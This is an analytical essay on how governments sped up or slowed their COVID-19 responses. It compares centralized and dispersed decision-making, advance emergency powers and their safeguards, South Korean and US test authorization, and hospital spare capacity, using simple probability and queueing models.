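Doctors' involvement in operational decisions rose by 9 percentage points in departments that COVID-19 fully affected, relative to departments it didn't affect. Average involvement barely changed, from 2.91 to 2.87 on a five-point scale, so the figures imply that involvement rose by only about 3 percentage points in the hardest-hit departments and fell by about 6 in unaffected ones. There was no such linear relationship for strategic decisions, though involvement may have fallen in moderately affected departments.

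Østergaard-Nielsen interprets the result as managers giving up some speed to get more information. That is plausible because some intensive care departments had to triple their capacity within 8 to 10 days, and their directors couldn't have known how to rearrange every ward and shift. But he didn't measure how long any decision took.

Evidence from US cities suggests that moderate arrangements work better than extreme ones. The public affairs researcher Hala Altamimi studied this using a national survey of city governments and summarized her research for ICMA, an association of local government managers. She recommends involving department heads but not all staff in disruptive changes, such as merging departments. Wider participation helps with less disruptive changes, such as a new IT system. Her research measured how well cities carried out organizational changes, which is quite different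 from how fast they responded to an emergency.

None of these surveys timed decisions. Foged and Houlberg and Østergaard-Nielsen measured where decisions happened or who took part, while Bentzen and Torfing collected managers' impressions of speed. The cross-national studies used dates, and the one on lockdown timing found that federal states locked down sooner than unitary ones. That result should also be interpreted with caution, because a federal country has many governments that could act first.

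### Germany's dispersed authority

In Germany, many decision-makers could act quickly without waiting for orders. The 16 states are independent of the federal government in most matters, including health care and disaster management. Self-governing bodies of professional associations and interest groups handle most of the health system's operations, and about 400 local health authorities carry out infection control. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, advises these authorities but had no formal authority over them when the pandemic began.

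By mid-January 2020 a German university hospital had developed a test for the virus and published the method. A nearby biotech company contacted the researchers and began making test kits in large numbers. Health insurers quickly agreed to pay for tests, and laboratories around the country could start testing soon after the virus arrived, without needing a national leader to approve a testing strategy first.

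Dispersed authority worked less smoothly when every institution had to do the same thing. After the 2009 swine flu, Germany had set up a database of hospital resources, but only 85 of about 2,000 hospitals took part. In 2020 medical associations and state authorities revived it to track intensive care beds, and more than 95 percent of hospitals with intensive care units joined voluntarily. The health ministry then made daily reports compulsory, which brought in the rest. Hospitals joined within weeks once the need was urgent, but if participation had been compulsory from 2010, the database might have been ready in January 2020.

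Buying protective equipment caused a similar problem. Each hospital had a reason to order more than it needed in case supplies ran out, which made shortages worse for others. Federal agencies set up a joint purchasing programme so that states wouldn't bid against each other, but hospitals and states could still buy their own. Hospitals cut their excess orders once they trusted that deliveries would come.

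Chancellor Angela Merkel negotiated restrictions on public life with the heads of Germany's 16 states. They agreed on common measures in March and left room for local changes. The first restrictions came on 10 March, slightly earlier than in Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK, so negotiating with 16 state governments didn't make Germany unusually slow. The agreement weakened in late April, after infections had fallen. Some state leaders who hoped to succeed Merkel pushed to lift restrictions faster, and others wanted to keep them longer.

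Germany's good results in the first wave don't prove that its decentralized structure caused them. It also had more nurses and doctors per person than any other G7 country, and a strong laboratory network. Spain and Brazil also give their regions considerable power, and both struggled to coordinate different levels of government.

### One decision-maker or many

Some simple arithmetic explains how dispersed authority can look both faster and slower than central control. Suppose that each of 16 states has a 10 percent chance of deciding to act on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one acts on the first day is

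1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

If 16 states each have an independent 10 percent chance of acting on any given day, the first acts after little more than a day on average, and the last after about 33 days. A single national government with the same daily chance takes 10 days on average, and then covers the whole country at once. If all 16 states have to agree before any may act, they all wait for the slowest, about 33 days on average.

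With many decision-makers, the first therefore acts soonest, but it takes longest for all of them to act. Requiring them all to agree removes the early start, which is their main advantage. Having many decision-makers also leads to more false alarms. If each state has a 2 percent chance of overreacting to a harmless cluster of cases, there is a 28 percent chance that at least one will. However, the harm stays mostly within that state, and the others can watch what happens.

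Real states aren't independent. They read the same reports and often listen to the same experts, so they may all miss the same threat. They also copy each other, which shortens the wait for the last state. Meetings like Merkel's can shorten it further, as long as participants still want an agreement.

A single decision-maker avoids these negotiations but has limited time. If a national crisis team can settle 12 questions a day and local managers send it 30, the backlog grows by 18 a day. After a week, 126 questions are waiting, which is more than 10 days of work. Each decision may take only an hour, but local managers wait more than a week for an answer. Altamimi makes a similar point about chief executives, whose limited time and attention are under more strain in a crisis, when they also receive more information.

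The other weakness is that one person's mistake affects everyone. If a national adviser wrongly decides that a virus won't spread, other authorities may in practice be unable to disagree. With many decision-makers, some can act on a different judgment, and their results provide evidence about whether it works.

But many decision-makers can contradict each other. German states at first had different rules on whether hotels could accept travellers from areas with local outbreaks, and only later agreed to exempt people with a recent negative test. In Sweden, central authorities hadn't fully coordinated their response, so managers in a municipality and a county administrative board spent a lot of time interpreting regulations. The central authorities may have saved time by issuing rules without agreeing on them first, but this slowed local managers down.

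### Which decisions each arrangement speeds up

The evidence favors centralizing some types of decisions and decentralizing others over doing either for the whole response. No study has measured how long each type of decision takes under both arrangements, so the table is partly an inference from the cases and the arithmetic.

| Decision | Faster arrangement | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tests, isolating suspected cases, warning others | Many local decision-makers | Whoever sees the evidence first can act, and a mistake stays local |
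| Converting wards, reorganizing schools, moving staff | Local managers with their staff | They have the details, and questions sent upwards would join a queue |
| Border controls and nationwide restrictions | One national decision-maker | Gaps in coverage weaken the measure, and unanimous agreement takes as long as the slowest participant |
| Shared data systems and scarce supplies | One central body, with some local freedom | Everyone needs the same format, and separate buyers compete with each other |
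| Tightening restrictions during a local outbreak | Local authorities under a national threshold | They can act on local data without renegotiating the rule |

Giving one person national authority is hardest to justify when that person doesn't yet take the threat seriously. A local government that can close its own schools or ban events may then be the only one to act in time. National leaders can leave room for this by setting minimum measures and allowing stricter local ones.

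Germany tried a version of the approach in the last row in May 2020. Merkel and the state leaders agreed that restrictions could vary by region, but that states had to intervene wherever weekly infections passed a common threshold. Some states chose a stricter limit, while others didn't overrule their local authorities even after a district had passed the common threshold. The threshold therefore sped up the response only where someone was willing to enforce it.

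## Granting emergency powers in advance

Once it is clear who decides, the decision-maker still needs a law that allows the action. A government can pass that law before a crisis or during it. Passing it beforehand is meant to save time, but in 2020 some governments used their existing powers within days while others waited weeks.

### The parts of an emergency power

An emergency power has five parts: a trigger, a holder who decides whether the trigger has occurred, a set of permitted actions, a sunset clause, and oversight by a legislature, court or other body. *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021), a comparison for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, finds much the same parts in constitutional states of emergency around the world. Narrower emergency powers also have these parts.

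| Part | UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | US emergency authorization of tests | WHO international emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency that has begun or is about to, where existing law may not be enough | A declared emergency, a serious disease and no adequate approved alternative | An extraordinary event that could spread between countries and may need a joint response |
| Holder | The monarch, on ministers' advice | The health secretary opens the route, and the FDA decides on each product | WHO's director-general, after hearing an expert committee |
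| Permitted actions | Temporary rules on almost any subject | Use of an unapproved product that may reasonably be expected to work | Advice to governments, which they don't have to follow |
| Oversight | Parliament must approve the rules within seven days | The FDA monitors the product and can withdraw permission | The expert committee meets again to review the situation |
| End | After 30 days, unless ministers make new rules | When the declaration for that type of product ends | The advice lapses after three months unless WHO renews it |

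A badly designed trigger can make an emergency power useless or force a government to take more power than it needs. Ireland's constitution allows a state of emergency only for war or armed rebellion, and only a handful of constitutions mention health emergencies. The Solomon Islands government wanted to close its borders before the virus arrived, but it could do so only under a full constitutional emergency, so it had to take very broad powers to carry out one fairly narrow measure.

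Triggers also differ in how much judgment they require. Anyone can check whether a country has confirmed its first case, but confirmation may come late. A trigger such as "a serious threat to public health" covers threats that nobody foresaw, but whoever holds the power must recognize the threat before using it.

### Four legal routes

Governments took four main routes to the powers they used in 2020, and many combined them:

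- A **constitutional emergency** lets the executive use powers that the constitution reserves for exceptional times, often including limits on some rights. Spain declared one of these, a "state of alarm", in March.
- An **emergency statute** is a law that a legislature passed earlier for crises in general, such as Finland's Emergency Powers Act of 2011.
- **Ordinary health law** covers infectious diseases in normal times as well. Singapore relied on its Infectious Diseases Act, which it had strengthened because of SARS.
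- A **new statute** is a law that the legislature passes during the crisis. France created a "state of health emergency" this way in late March.

About 90 percent of constitutions provide for emergencies, but many governments preferred not to use those provisions. In a 2020 survey of 106 countries that Houlihan and Underwood cite, a slight majority based their powers on ordinary legislation, though most of these could have declared a constitutional emergency. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023), compiled by an international network of legal scholars, classifies 47 jurisdictions by whether and how national authorities formally declared an emergency. Of these, 19 declared one under a statute, 5 under the constitution and 9 under both, while 14 declared none.

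These categories are rougher than they look. Lex-Atlas lists Hungary's declaration as statutory, while Houlihan and Underwood count it as constitutional.

The type of declaration is a poor guide to how fast a government responded. Taiwan and Singapore were among the fastest and declared no emergency, but neither did the UK or Sweden. South Korea is in the statutory group with the Netherlands, Italy and the United States. A government could act early under a modest health law, or declare a formal emergency only after its hospitals had begun to fill.

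Doubts about legality also didn't always hold governments back. New Zealand went into lockdown in March 2020 under a health law from 1956. A court later found that the stay-at-home rules had been unlawful for the first nine days because officials hadn't issued a proper written order (Rodrigues 2021, *Legal Approaches to Responding to Emergencies*). New Zealanders had stayed at home anyway, so weak legal preparation led to a breach of rights rather than a delay. Parliament passed a dedicated COVID-19 law in May.

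Japan's government had more limited powers. An amendment obtained on 13 March allowed it to declare an emergency over COVID-19, but even then it could only ask people to stay at home, with no penalty for those who refused. Rodrigues reports that most people in Japan were willing to comply. A country where fewer people would comply voluntarily might need stronger powers to get the same result.

### Ready powers, used and unused

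The Netherlands listed COVID-19 on 27 January, which gave the health minister the power to direct the response and give orders to the heads of the 25 safety regions. The government's expert advisers saw no need for such orders, and the first restrictions came 45 days after the listing.

The Dutch law clearly defined what would trigger the emergency power and who would hold it, and the trigger worked. But the law didn't require the holder to decide anything. A law could require a minister who gains such a power to tell parliament within a week how they intend to use it, or why they don't intend to. This requirement wouldn't have changed the experts' minds, but it would have made them defend their judgment in public while there was still time to question it.

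The UK had two sets of powers ready. One, the Civil Contingencies Act, lets ministers make emergency rules almost immediately, but the government never used it. Ministers considered it a last resort for when there is no time to legislate, and they thought they had time.

The other was the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had extended in 2008. Ministers used it on 10 February to make rules for detaining people who might be infected. They used it again for the first national lockdown, which Boris Johnson announced on 23 March and which became legally binding on 26 March. Parliament took six days, from 19 to 25 March, to pass the Coronavirus Act, a new statute on matters such as staffing, courts and schools.

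Some lawyers argued that the 1984 Act was meant to restrict particular people or places and couldn't be used to lock down the whole population. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in December 2020. Either way, the power had existed for years and ministers had already used part of it in February, so a lack of legal authority can't explain why the UK restricted gatherings so late.

The choice of law did affect parliamentary scrutiny. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, Parliament would have had to approve the lockdown rules within seven days, and could have amended them. The 1984 Act let ministers make the rules before seeking approval, and the House of Commons didn't debate them until 4 May.

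Taiwan had written emergency powers into its communicable disease law after SARS. The law lets the government set up a Central Epidemic Command Center, which can direct other ministries and local governments. Taiwan activated it on 20 January, the day before the first confirmed case, and the health minister soon took charge. Ministries therefore didn't have to negotiate over who would lead, and staff already knew what the center was for.

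Taiwan also passed a new statute on 25 February, when the command center had already been running for five weeks. The statute added funding and penalties, and it let the head of the command center take any "necessary" measures, a clause that some Taiwanese lawyers considered far too vague. It was due to expire on 30 June 2021, but the legislature later extended it.

### How South Korea prepared to authorize tests

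Lockdown powers get most of the attention, but the clearest evidence that advance powers save time comes from a technical rule about diagnostic tests.

In 2015 one traveller brought MERS to South Korea, starting an outbreak that infected 186 people and killed 38. Nearly half of the patients caught it in hospitals, according to ProPublica's *How South Korea Scaled Coronavirus Testing While the US Fell Dangerously Behind*. With too few tests, sick people went from hospital to hospital looking for a diagnosis.

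South Korea had no approved MERS test, so hospitals and private laboratories had to use products meant only for research. It took time to work out whether this was legal and which products were reliable. Private laboratories joined the testing in early June, when the number of patients was already starting to fall.

Afterwards the government created an emergency authorization, which lets hospitals temporarily use an unlicensed test if no approved one exists. A 2016 revision of the infectious disease law also gave the country's disease control agency more authority over local governments and private companies (Lee, 2020, *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*).

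The agency first used the new route in 2016, for the Zika virus. Finding suitable tests, recruiting private laboratories and getting them started took about 60 days. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that the same steps took 10 days in 2020. If the steps had taken 60 days again, private laboratories would have started at the end of March, about a month after the country's first wave peaked.

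The law explains only part of the 50-day improvement. Park and colleagues, who work for the agency, attribute much of the improvement to practice. The COVID-19 and Zika tests worked on the same principle, so officials could reuse their procedures for evaluating tests and training laboratories. They also acknowledge that South Korea would have been much slower without its own test manufacturers.

### The same starting date, two different outcomes

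South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January, and both authorized their first test on 4 February.

| Date (2020) | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 29 January | Officials meet more than 20 companies, invite applications and publish a test method | The CDC is developing its own test |
| 4 February | The regulator authorizes one company's test | The FDA authorizes the CDC's test |
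| 7 to 12 February | 47 medical institutions start testing; a second company gets authorization | First 10, then 26 public laboratories report a faulty component |
| 20 to 21 February | Testing of about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu begins | Only seven public health laboratories are using the CDC's test |
| 27 to 29 February | Two more companies get authorization | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it reviews them |

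On 25 February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that South Korea had run more than 35,000 tests, while the United States had tested 426 people, not counting those on evacuation flights. Per person, South Korea had done roughly 500 times as much testing. By mid-March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people and US laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, which still left South Korea with about thirty times as much testing per person.

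The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 test, the CDC's kit, one day after receiving the complete application, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's inspector general. The problem was that no other test was authorized until 29 February.

US hospital and university laboratories could normally develop and use their own tests without going through the FDA first. The emergency declaration opened a faster route for companies with new products, but it also required laboratories to get authorization for their own tests. In Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a reprinted Reuters report, Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the declaration had made rules stricter for tests while easing them for vaccines and antiviral drugs.

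The law let laboratories apply for authorization to use tests other than the CDC's. But many didn't know this, and those that did had trouble getting the patient samples needed to show that a test worked. Some were also afraid to try. Florida health officials interviewed for *Preparing for the next pandemic* said they had been told that using a test without CDC approval would jeopardize their federal funding. One said they had sat idle for almost all of February.

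So the country depended on one kit, and it didn't work in most public laboratories. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that the CDC had sent out kits before finishing its quality checks. The laboratory in charge normally did research and had no procedures for manufacturing test kits. Under time pressure, a second CDC laboratory had made both the kit's ingredients and the viral material for checking them, which it would usually keep apart to avoid contamination. An FDA official who visited in February concluded that contamination during manufacturing caused the failure, but the CDC's own investigation couldn't determine the cause.

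South Korean companies had failures too. Only one of the early kits worked at first, according to the Reuters report, but more than 20 companies had been invited to try. If each developer has just a 20 percent chance of producing a working kit on the first attempt, a country that relies on one developer has an 80 percent chance of having no working kit. With 20 independent developers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. The Korean companies weren't fully independent, because they could all use the method the government had published, but the country could still get a working kit even if many of them failed.

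The FDA was also slow to find out that the CDC's test had failed so widely. It normally deals with a test's developers, not the laboratories that use it, so it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing. It learned otherwise from news reports. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC said only seven laboratories were using the test, but that this was enough to meet the country's needs. Three days later, the laboratories' association wrote to the FDA asking it to let laboratories use their own tests.

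On 29 February the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could begin testing once they had checked their tests and notified the agency, and could apply for authorization within 15 working days. Only seven laboratories had notified it a week later, rising to 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. The slow start suggests that the rule was only one of several obstacles, including shortages of samples and supplies. Still, if the FDA had announced the same policy on 4 February, the laboratories could have spent February working on the other obstacles.

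### Quick authorization and bad tests

The FDA had reason to be careful, because infected people who test negative may go out and infect others. Alberto Gutierrez, who used to run the FDA's office for diagnostic tests, told Reuters that many companies try to profit from emergencies and that the agency didn't want a "Wild West".

Two senior FDA officials later wrote that the agency's policy of 29 February 2020 had made COVID-19 tests available sooner but had also let several poorly validated ones into use, according to the regulatory affairs news service RAPS. The FDA was even more permissive with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. From 16 March, companies could sell these without authorization if they had checked the test themselves and told the FDA. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. On 4 May the FDA started requiring their makers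 to apply for authorization.

South Korea also accepted weaker evidence than usual. Its regulator authorized the first test kits without clinical validation, as *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* notes. But officials compared each kit with the government's own method before authorizing it. Laboratories had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before using the kits, and the government cross-checked early results.

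South Korea had prepared these checks in advance, so it had a shorter review ready. A country that relaxes its rules in the middle of a crisis has to choose quickly between the full review and almost no review. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* recommends an emergency process that doesn't restrict tests that laboratories develop for their own use. That would have removed the US bottleneck, but the process would need something like South Korea's proficiency tests to keep out bad diagnostic tests.

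### The WHO alarm

WHO's power to declare an international emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that its member states revised in 2005 after SARS. The director-general makes the declaration after consulting a committee of outside experts and the country where the outbreak began. The committee only advises, but before 2020 no director-general had declared an emergency against its advice.

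The committee first met on 22 and 23 January. Some members thought the outbreak already qualified. Others thought it was too early, because there were few cases abroad and no confirmed spread between people outside China. Several also objected to the all-or-nothing design of the alarm. WHO could declare an emergency or not, with no intermediate level for an outbreak that was worrying but still mostly in one country. (Member states have since changed the regulations.)

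By the time the committee met again a week later, the virus had spread from person to person in Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States. The members now agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared it one on 30 January.

WHO's emergency declaration created few obligations. WHO gave all countries non-binding advice to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace contacts, and not to restrict travel or trade. The International Health Regulations already required states to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. A state did not have to explain a failure to act, but it had to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours if it went further than WHO's advice and seriously disrupted international travel.

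So the alarm put more of a burden on governments that acted strongly than on those that waited. An earlier declaration might have gained a week at most, and governments that ignored the alarm throughout February might well have ignored it a week earlier too.

A national law can give a WHO emergency declaration more force by making it a trigger for emergency powers. South Korea first used its emergency authorization in 2016, after WHO had declared an emergency over Zika. In 2020 it invited applications for COVID-19 tests on 28 January, two days before WHO declared an emergency. A law that required a WHO declaration first would have delayed this by two days. It seems better to treat the declaration as one of several sufficient triggers, so that a government can act before WHO does but has to consider acting once WHO has.

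WHO has an emergency route for tests as well. It listed its first COVID-19 test on 3 April, 64 days after declaring the emergency.

### Abuse of emergency powers

Powers that let a government act quickly against a virus can also help it act against its critics. Hungary is the best-known example from 2020. On 11 March Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" under the constitution and banned large events. Its emergency decrees would lapse after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March parliament, where Orbán's alliance had a two-thirds majority, passed a law that let the government keep ruling by decree with no end date. The law also set a penalty of up to five years in prison for spreading false information that hampers the response to an emergency.

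Houlihan and Underwood report that the government limited people's data protection rights by decree and reportedly used restrictions on false news to prevent criticism. The state of danger ended in June, but the government declared a new one in November.

Hungary's government imposed its first restrictions almost three weeks before the law of 30 March, using a power that expired after 15 days. The law removed that time limit, which helped the government avoid scrutiny, but the earlier restrictions suggest that it did not need unlimited powers to respond quickly.

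Other governments prolonged emergency powers or limited oversight of them in less dramatic ways. Samoa had recorded only two cases by December 2020 but was still under the state of emergency it had declared in March. Thailand relied on a 2005 emergency decree, originally a response to local violence, which gave parliament no say in the prime minister's decision. Papua New Guinea's constitution provides for close parliamentary supervision of emergencies, so in July the government passed a pandemic law with similar powers and much less supervision.

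Some evidence from before COVID-19 suggests that broader emergency powers don't save lives. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared how countries with different emergency constitutions coped with natural disasters. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, after controlling for the severity of the disaster. Basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected the result on deaths, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with such constitutions may also differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier, so the finding casts doubt on broad powers but doesn't prove that they cause deaths.

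### Safeguards that don't slow the response

Most of the usual safeguards apply after the government has acted, so they cause little delay at the start. Under many constitutions, the executive can declare an emergency at once, but the declaration lapses unless the legislature approves it within a set period, ranging from 24 hours in Fiji to 30 days in Spain. Requiring approval before a declaration, as is common in Latin America, is more likely to cause delay. Some countries also make renewal harder over time. In South Africa, the first approval needs an absolute majority and each extension needs three-fifths.

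Sunset clauses were common in 2020. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 found them in most emergency declarations and in a large majority of the new COVID-19 statutes. Portugal's declarations lasted 15 days at a time and Finland's could last six months, while Brazil's ran until WHO ended its own emergency. Short periods force regular debate, but legislators may start renewing the declarations out of habit. Requiring the government to show what each measure has achieved would let them base their votes on results as well as on whether the virus is still present.

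Courts are another check. They took part in the pandemic response in 51 percent of democracies and 27 percent of other countries, according to a 2020 study that Houlihan and Underwood cite. But courts usually act late, and some governments, including those of El Salvador, Israel and Slovenia, defied or openly questioned rulings against their emergency measures. Written safeguards are weakest in the countries that need them most, where the courts and parliament aren't independent.

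Strict safeguards can also backfire if they apply only to a formal state of emergency. Observers suggest that Poland's government avoided declaring a constitutional emergency partly because parliament could then have reviewed its measures. Sri Lanka's government may have avoided declaring one because it would have had to recall the parliament it had dissolved. Both governments imposed restrictions anyway, on other legal grounds. Attaching the safeguards to the measures themselves would be safer. A ban on leaving home would then need parliament's approval within the same number of days whether it rested on the constitution, a health law or a new statute.

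Some emergency powers need stronger safeguards than others. Letting hospitals use a new test is easy to reverse and hard to turn against political opponents, so an agency could have that power with a low threshold for using it and a routine review. Confining a whole population to their homes calls for a higher threshold, an early expiry date and a vote.

### Which delays the powers shorten

Legal powers do not directly shorten the first interval, from warning to recognition. The Dutch minister had the authority in January and British ministers had it throughout, but neither government believed it would soon need to restrict daily life. A trigger can prompt officials to examine a threat, as the Dutch listing should have done, but someone still has to conclude that the threat is serious.

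Granting powers in advance shortens the second interval, from recognition to decision, but often only slightly. Governments that wanted new laws in March 2020 got them fast. The UK passed a long and complicated statute in six days, and Denmark's parliament amended its epidemic law in about 12 hours. By comparison, six weeks went by between the WHO alarm and the first Dutch restrictions. But passing laws in days leaves almost no time to find mistakes or argue about safeguards, which is a good reason to write them beforehand even if it saves only a few days.

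The most time can be saved in the third interval, from decision to effect, when many organizations need permission before they can act. South Korea decided to expand testing in late January and had private laboratories at work 10 days later. US laboratories had the skills to develop tests but spent most of February waiting for a working kit or for permission to use their own. A power that lets other organizations start work can therefore save weeks, if the agency has already worked out how to check what they produce.

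Another reason the savings in the second interval were small is that by mid-March most politicians were frightened enough to pass almost any emergency measure. In January only a few officials were worried, and they could use only the powers they already had. Taiwan reclassified the disease on 15 January, five days before Chinese experts confirmed that it spread between people. Few parliaments would have passed a new emergency law on the evidence available then.

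## Keeping spare capacity

Organizations need some slack before a crisis starts. A government can carry out a decision quickly only if somebody has the people, equipment, money and knowledge to do it, and a sudden crisis takes more of these than normal work does. For example, permission to run a new test is little help to a laboratory whose staff are already fully occupied.

### Types of slack

Richard Cyert and James March gave one of the first definitions of slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw an organization as a coalition of employees, owners, suppliers and others, each of whom must get enough out of it to stay. Slack is the difference between the organization's resources and the payments needed to hold the coalition together. By this definition, slack includes salaries higher than needed to keep staff, as well as empty hospital beds.

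L. J. Bourgeois defined slack in 1981 as a cushion of resources that allows an organization to adapt successfully to pressure. This is closer to what crisis planners want, but it makes slack helpful by definition. A warehouse of expired masks wouldn't count, because it wouldn't help anyone adapt. To find out whether slack speeds up a response, we need to define it as surplus and then check whether the surplus helped.

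Van de Baan, Hameleers and colleagues (2026), in *Cut them some slack*, distinguish three types:

- **Free slack**, which researchers call unabsorbed, is available at once, like savings.
- **Absorbed slack** is part of daily operations, like an extra nurse on every shift. Managers can recover it, but they have to reorganize the work first.
- **Potential slack** is what an organization could get from outside, mainly by borrowing.

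Staff waiting for work are free slack in practice, but studies usually count all surplus staff as absorbed slack because annual accounts don't show who has time to spare.

### Why governments cut it

Neoclassical economists treat slack as waste, because the same money could produce something now. Some also worry that managers will spend a surplus on their own power or job security. Other researchers think some slack helps an organization but too much makes it complacent.

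The first view strongly influenced governments. *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (Hood, 1991) describes "new public management", a set of reform ideas that spread through many rich countries from the late 1970s. One of these ideas was that the public sector should "do more with less". *Slack in public administration* (Busch, 2002) goes further and describes reducing slack as the purpose of many of the new techniques. But Hood also points out that older ideas of good administration had emphasized eliminating duplication, so these reforms weren't the only reason governments disliked spare capacity.

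English hospitals had about 299,000 beds in 1987/88 and 141,000 at the start of 2020, according to figures compiled by Sally Ruane. About half of the fall came from closing beds for people with mental illness or learning disabilities, many of whom now live outside hospitals. General and acute beds still fell by 44 percent. The Health Foundation's *REAL Centre Projections* (2021) show that available beds fell by 5 percent between 2010/11 and 2018/19 while admissions rose by 15 percent, so annual admissions per bed rose by about 21 percent.

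Hospitals could manage this partly because patients went home sooner, which is a gain in efficiency. The saving appears in every annual budget, but the loss of flexibility goes unnoticed until there is a surge in patients. *To Uncertainty and Beyond*, a study of what hospitals need to cope with changing conditions, concludes that COVID-19 exposed how much flexibility they had given up for efficiency.

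### How a surge affects a busy unit

A simple queue shows why a unit that works well in normal times can fail quickly. Suppose that a laboratory handles one case at a time. Let s be the average time it spends on a case and u its utilization, the share of its capacity that it uses. The average time a case spends in the laboratory, including waiting, is

T = s/(1 − u)

At 60 percent utilization, T is 2.5 times s. If arrivals then rise by 50 percent, utilization rises to 90 percent and T to 10 times s, so cases take four times as long. A laboratory that normally runs at 80 percent would need 120 percent of its capacity to handle the same surge. If it can process 10 cases a day, 12 now arrive, so the backlog grows by 2 a day and reaches 60 after a month of the surge.

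| Normal utilization | Normal time per case | Time after a 50% surge | Largest surge the unit can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × s | 4 × s | Just under 100% |
| 60% | 2.5 × s | 10 × s | Just under 67% |
| 65% | 2.9 × s | 40 × s | Just under 54% |
| 80% | 5 × s | Grows without end | Just under 25% |
| 90% | 10 × s | Grows without end | Just under 11% |

The model assumes that cases arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies a lot, that nobody leaves the queue, and that the unit works at a constant speed. It also gives long-run averages, so a surge of a few days does less damage than the table suggests.

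The assumption that cases are handled one at a time matters most. In a ten-bed unit, a new patient waits only if all ten beds are full. With the other assumptions unchanged, going from 60 to 90 percent utilization lengthens the average stay, including waiting, by about 60 percent rather than quadrupling it. Large units can therefore run fuller than small ones, but a unit of any size falls behind when a surge exceeds its capacity.

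The model also shows why the economists' objection is serious. A unit needs a third more capacity to do the same normal work at 60 percent utilization instead of 80 percent, and somebody has to pay for that extra capacity every year.

### UK hospitals before and during the surge

The UK's health services entered the pandemic with few beds, high occupancy and many staff vacancies, according to *We coped, but only just* (2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's announcement of its Module 3 findings. Just before the crisis, four in five English hospitals had occupancy above 85 percent, which the think tank IPPR treated as the safe limit, and three in five were above 90 percent, according to IPPR figures reported by Ekklesia.

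Intensive care was nearly as full. On 30 January 2020, the day of the WHO alarm, patients filled 83.3 percent of England's 3,654 intensive care beds, leaving about 610 free, according to Summers and Suntharalingam (2024), in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry*. By mid-April, COVID-19 patients alone filled 2,881 beds with mechanical ventilation, almost five times the number of intensive care beds that had been free in January.

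Hospitals found the space by sending patients home sooner and cancelling non-urgent operations for millions of people, as Hallett describes in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*. They also gave each specialist nurse more patients. Normally, each patient on a ventilator has their own specialist nurse. Summers and Suntharalingam report that emergency guidance allowed one nurse for up to six patients, while Hallett gives the limit as four. One nurse told the Inquiry that under the new ratios there was only time to manage the alarms, which suggests that one-to-one nursing was not slack that managers could recover in an emergency.

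Hallett concludes that the health system was overwhelmed, because many patients got worse care than usual and some who needed intensive care didn't get it. Health ministers maintained that it never was. Delays also grew much as the queue model predicts. Ambulances waited outside full hospitals, sometimes for hours, and couldn't answer other calls in the meantime.

A hospital can treat only as many patients as its scarcest resource allows. If it has 100 beds, oxygen for 80 patients and nurses for 60, it can treat 60. The UK started with 7,357 ventilators, including some for children and some from ambulances, and spent £569 million to secure 26,000 more devices. The government could buy machines within months, but specialist staff take years to train. The temporary Nightingale hospitals added a lot of floor space, but the health service couldn't staff or equip it at scale.

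Oxygen and electricity can also limit a hospital's capacity. Watford General Hospital declared a critical incident on 4 April 2020 because of problems with its oxygen supply. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, a study of one private hospital in Brazil, found 27 examples of slack in its space, power, oxygen and air treatment. Even there, the wards converted to intensive care probably had worse infrastructure than the units designed for it.

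### Germany's beds and laboratories

Before the pandemic, Germany had more than 29 intensive care beds per 100,000 people, compared with between 10 and 13 in Italy, France and Spain, according to *Assessment of Countries' Preparedness and Lockdown Effectiveness in Fighting COVID-19*. It had about 25,000 ventilators, while Italy had 3,000 and France 4,500. *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19* reports that the federal and state governments still agreed to double the number of intensive care beds. German hospitals also took in COVID-19 patients from other countries, according to *Workforce strategies during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

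Germany also had nearly 200 laboratories that could test for the virus, according to *Social Quarantine and Its Four Modes*. *Indirect implications of COVID-19 prevention strategies on non-communicable diseases* reports that they came to run more than 500,000 tests a week.

The laboratories are better evidence that spare capacity speeds up a response than the beds are. Spare testing capacity helps a government find out sooner how far a virus has spread, and lets contact tracers start sooner. Spare beds mostly reduce the harm from acting late.

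These figures measure total capacity, though, and don't show how much of it was idle in 2019. A country with many beds has little slack if they are nearly always full. Germany also had to create some of its spare capacity by postponing operations, which increased waiting times and put hospitals under financial pressure. *Tackling the Waves of COVID-19*, a study of how hospitals can plan for surges, lists intensive care capacity, extensive testing and early restrictions as possible reasons for Germany's mild first wave. Evidence from one country isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

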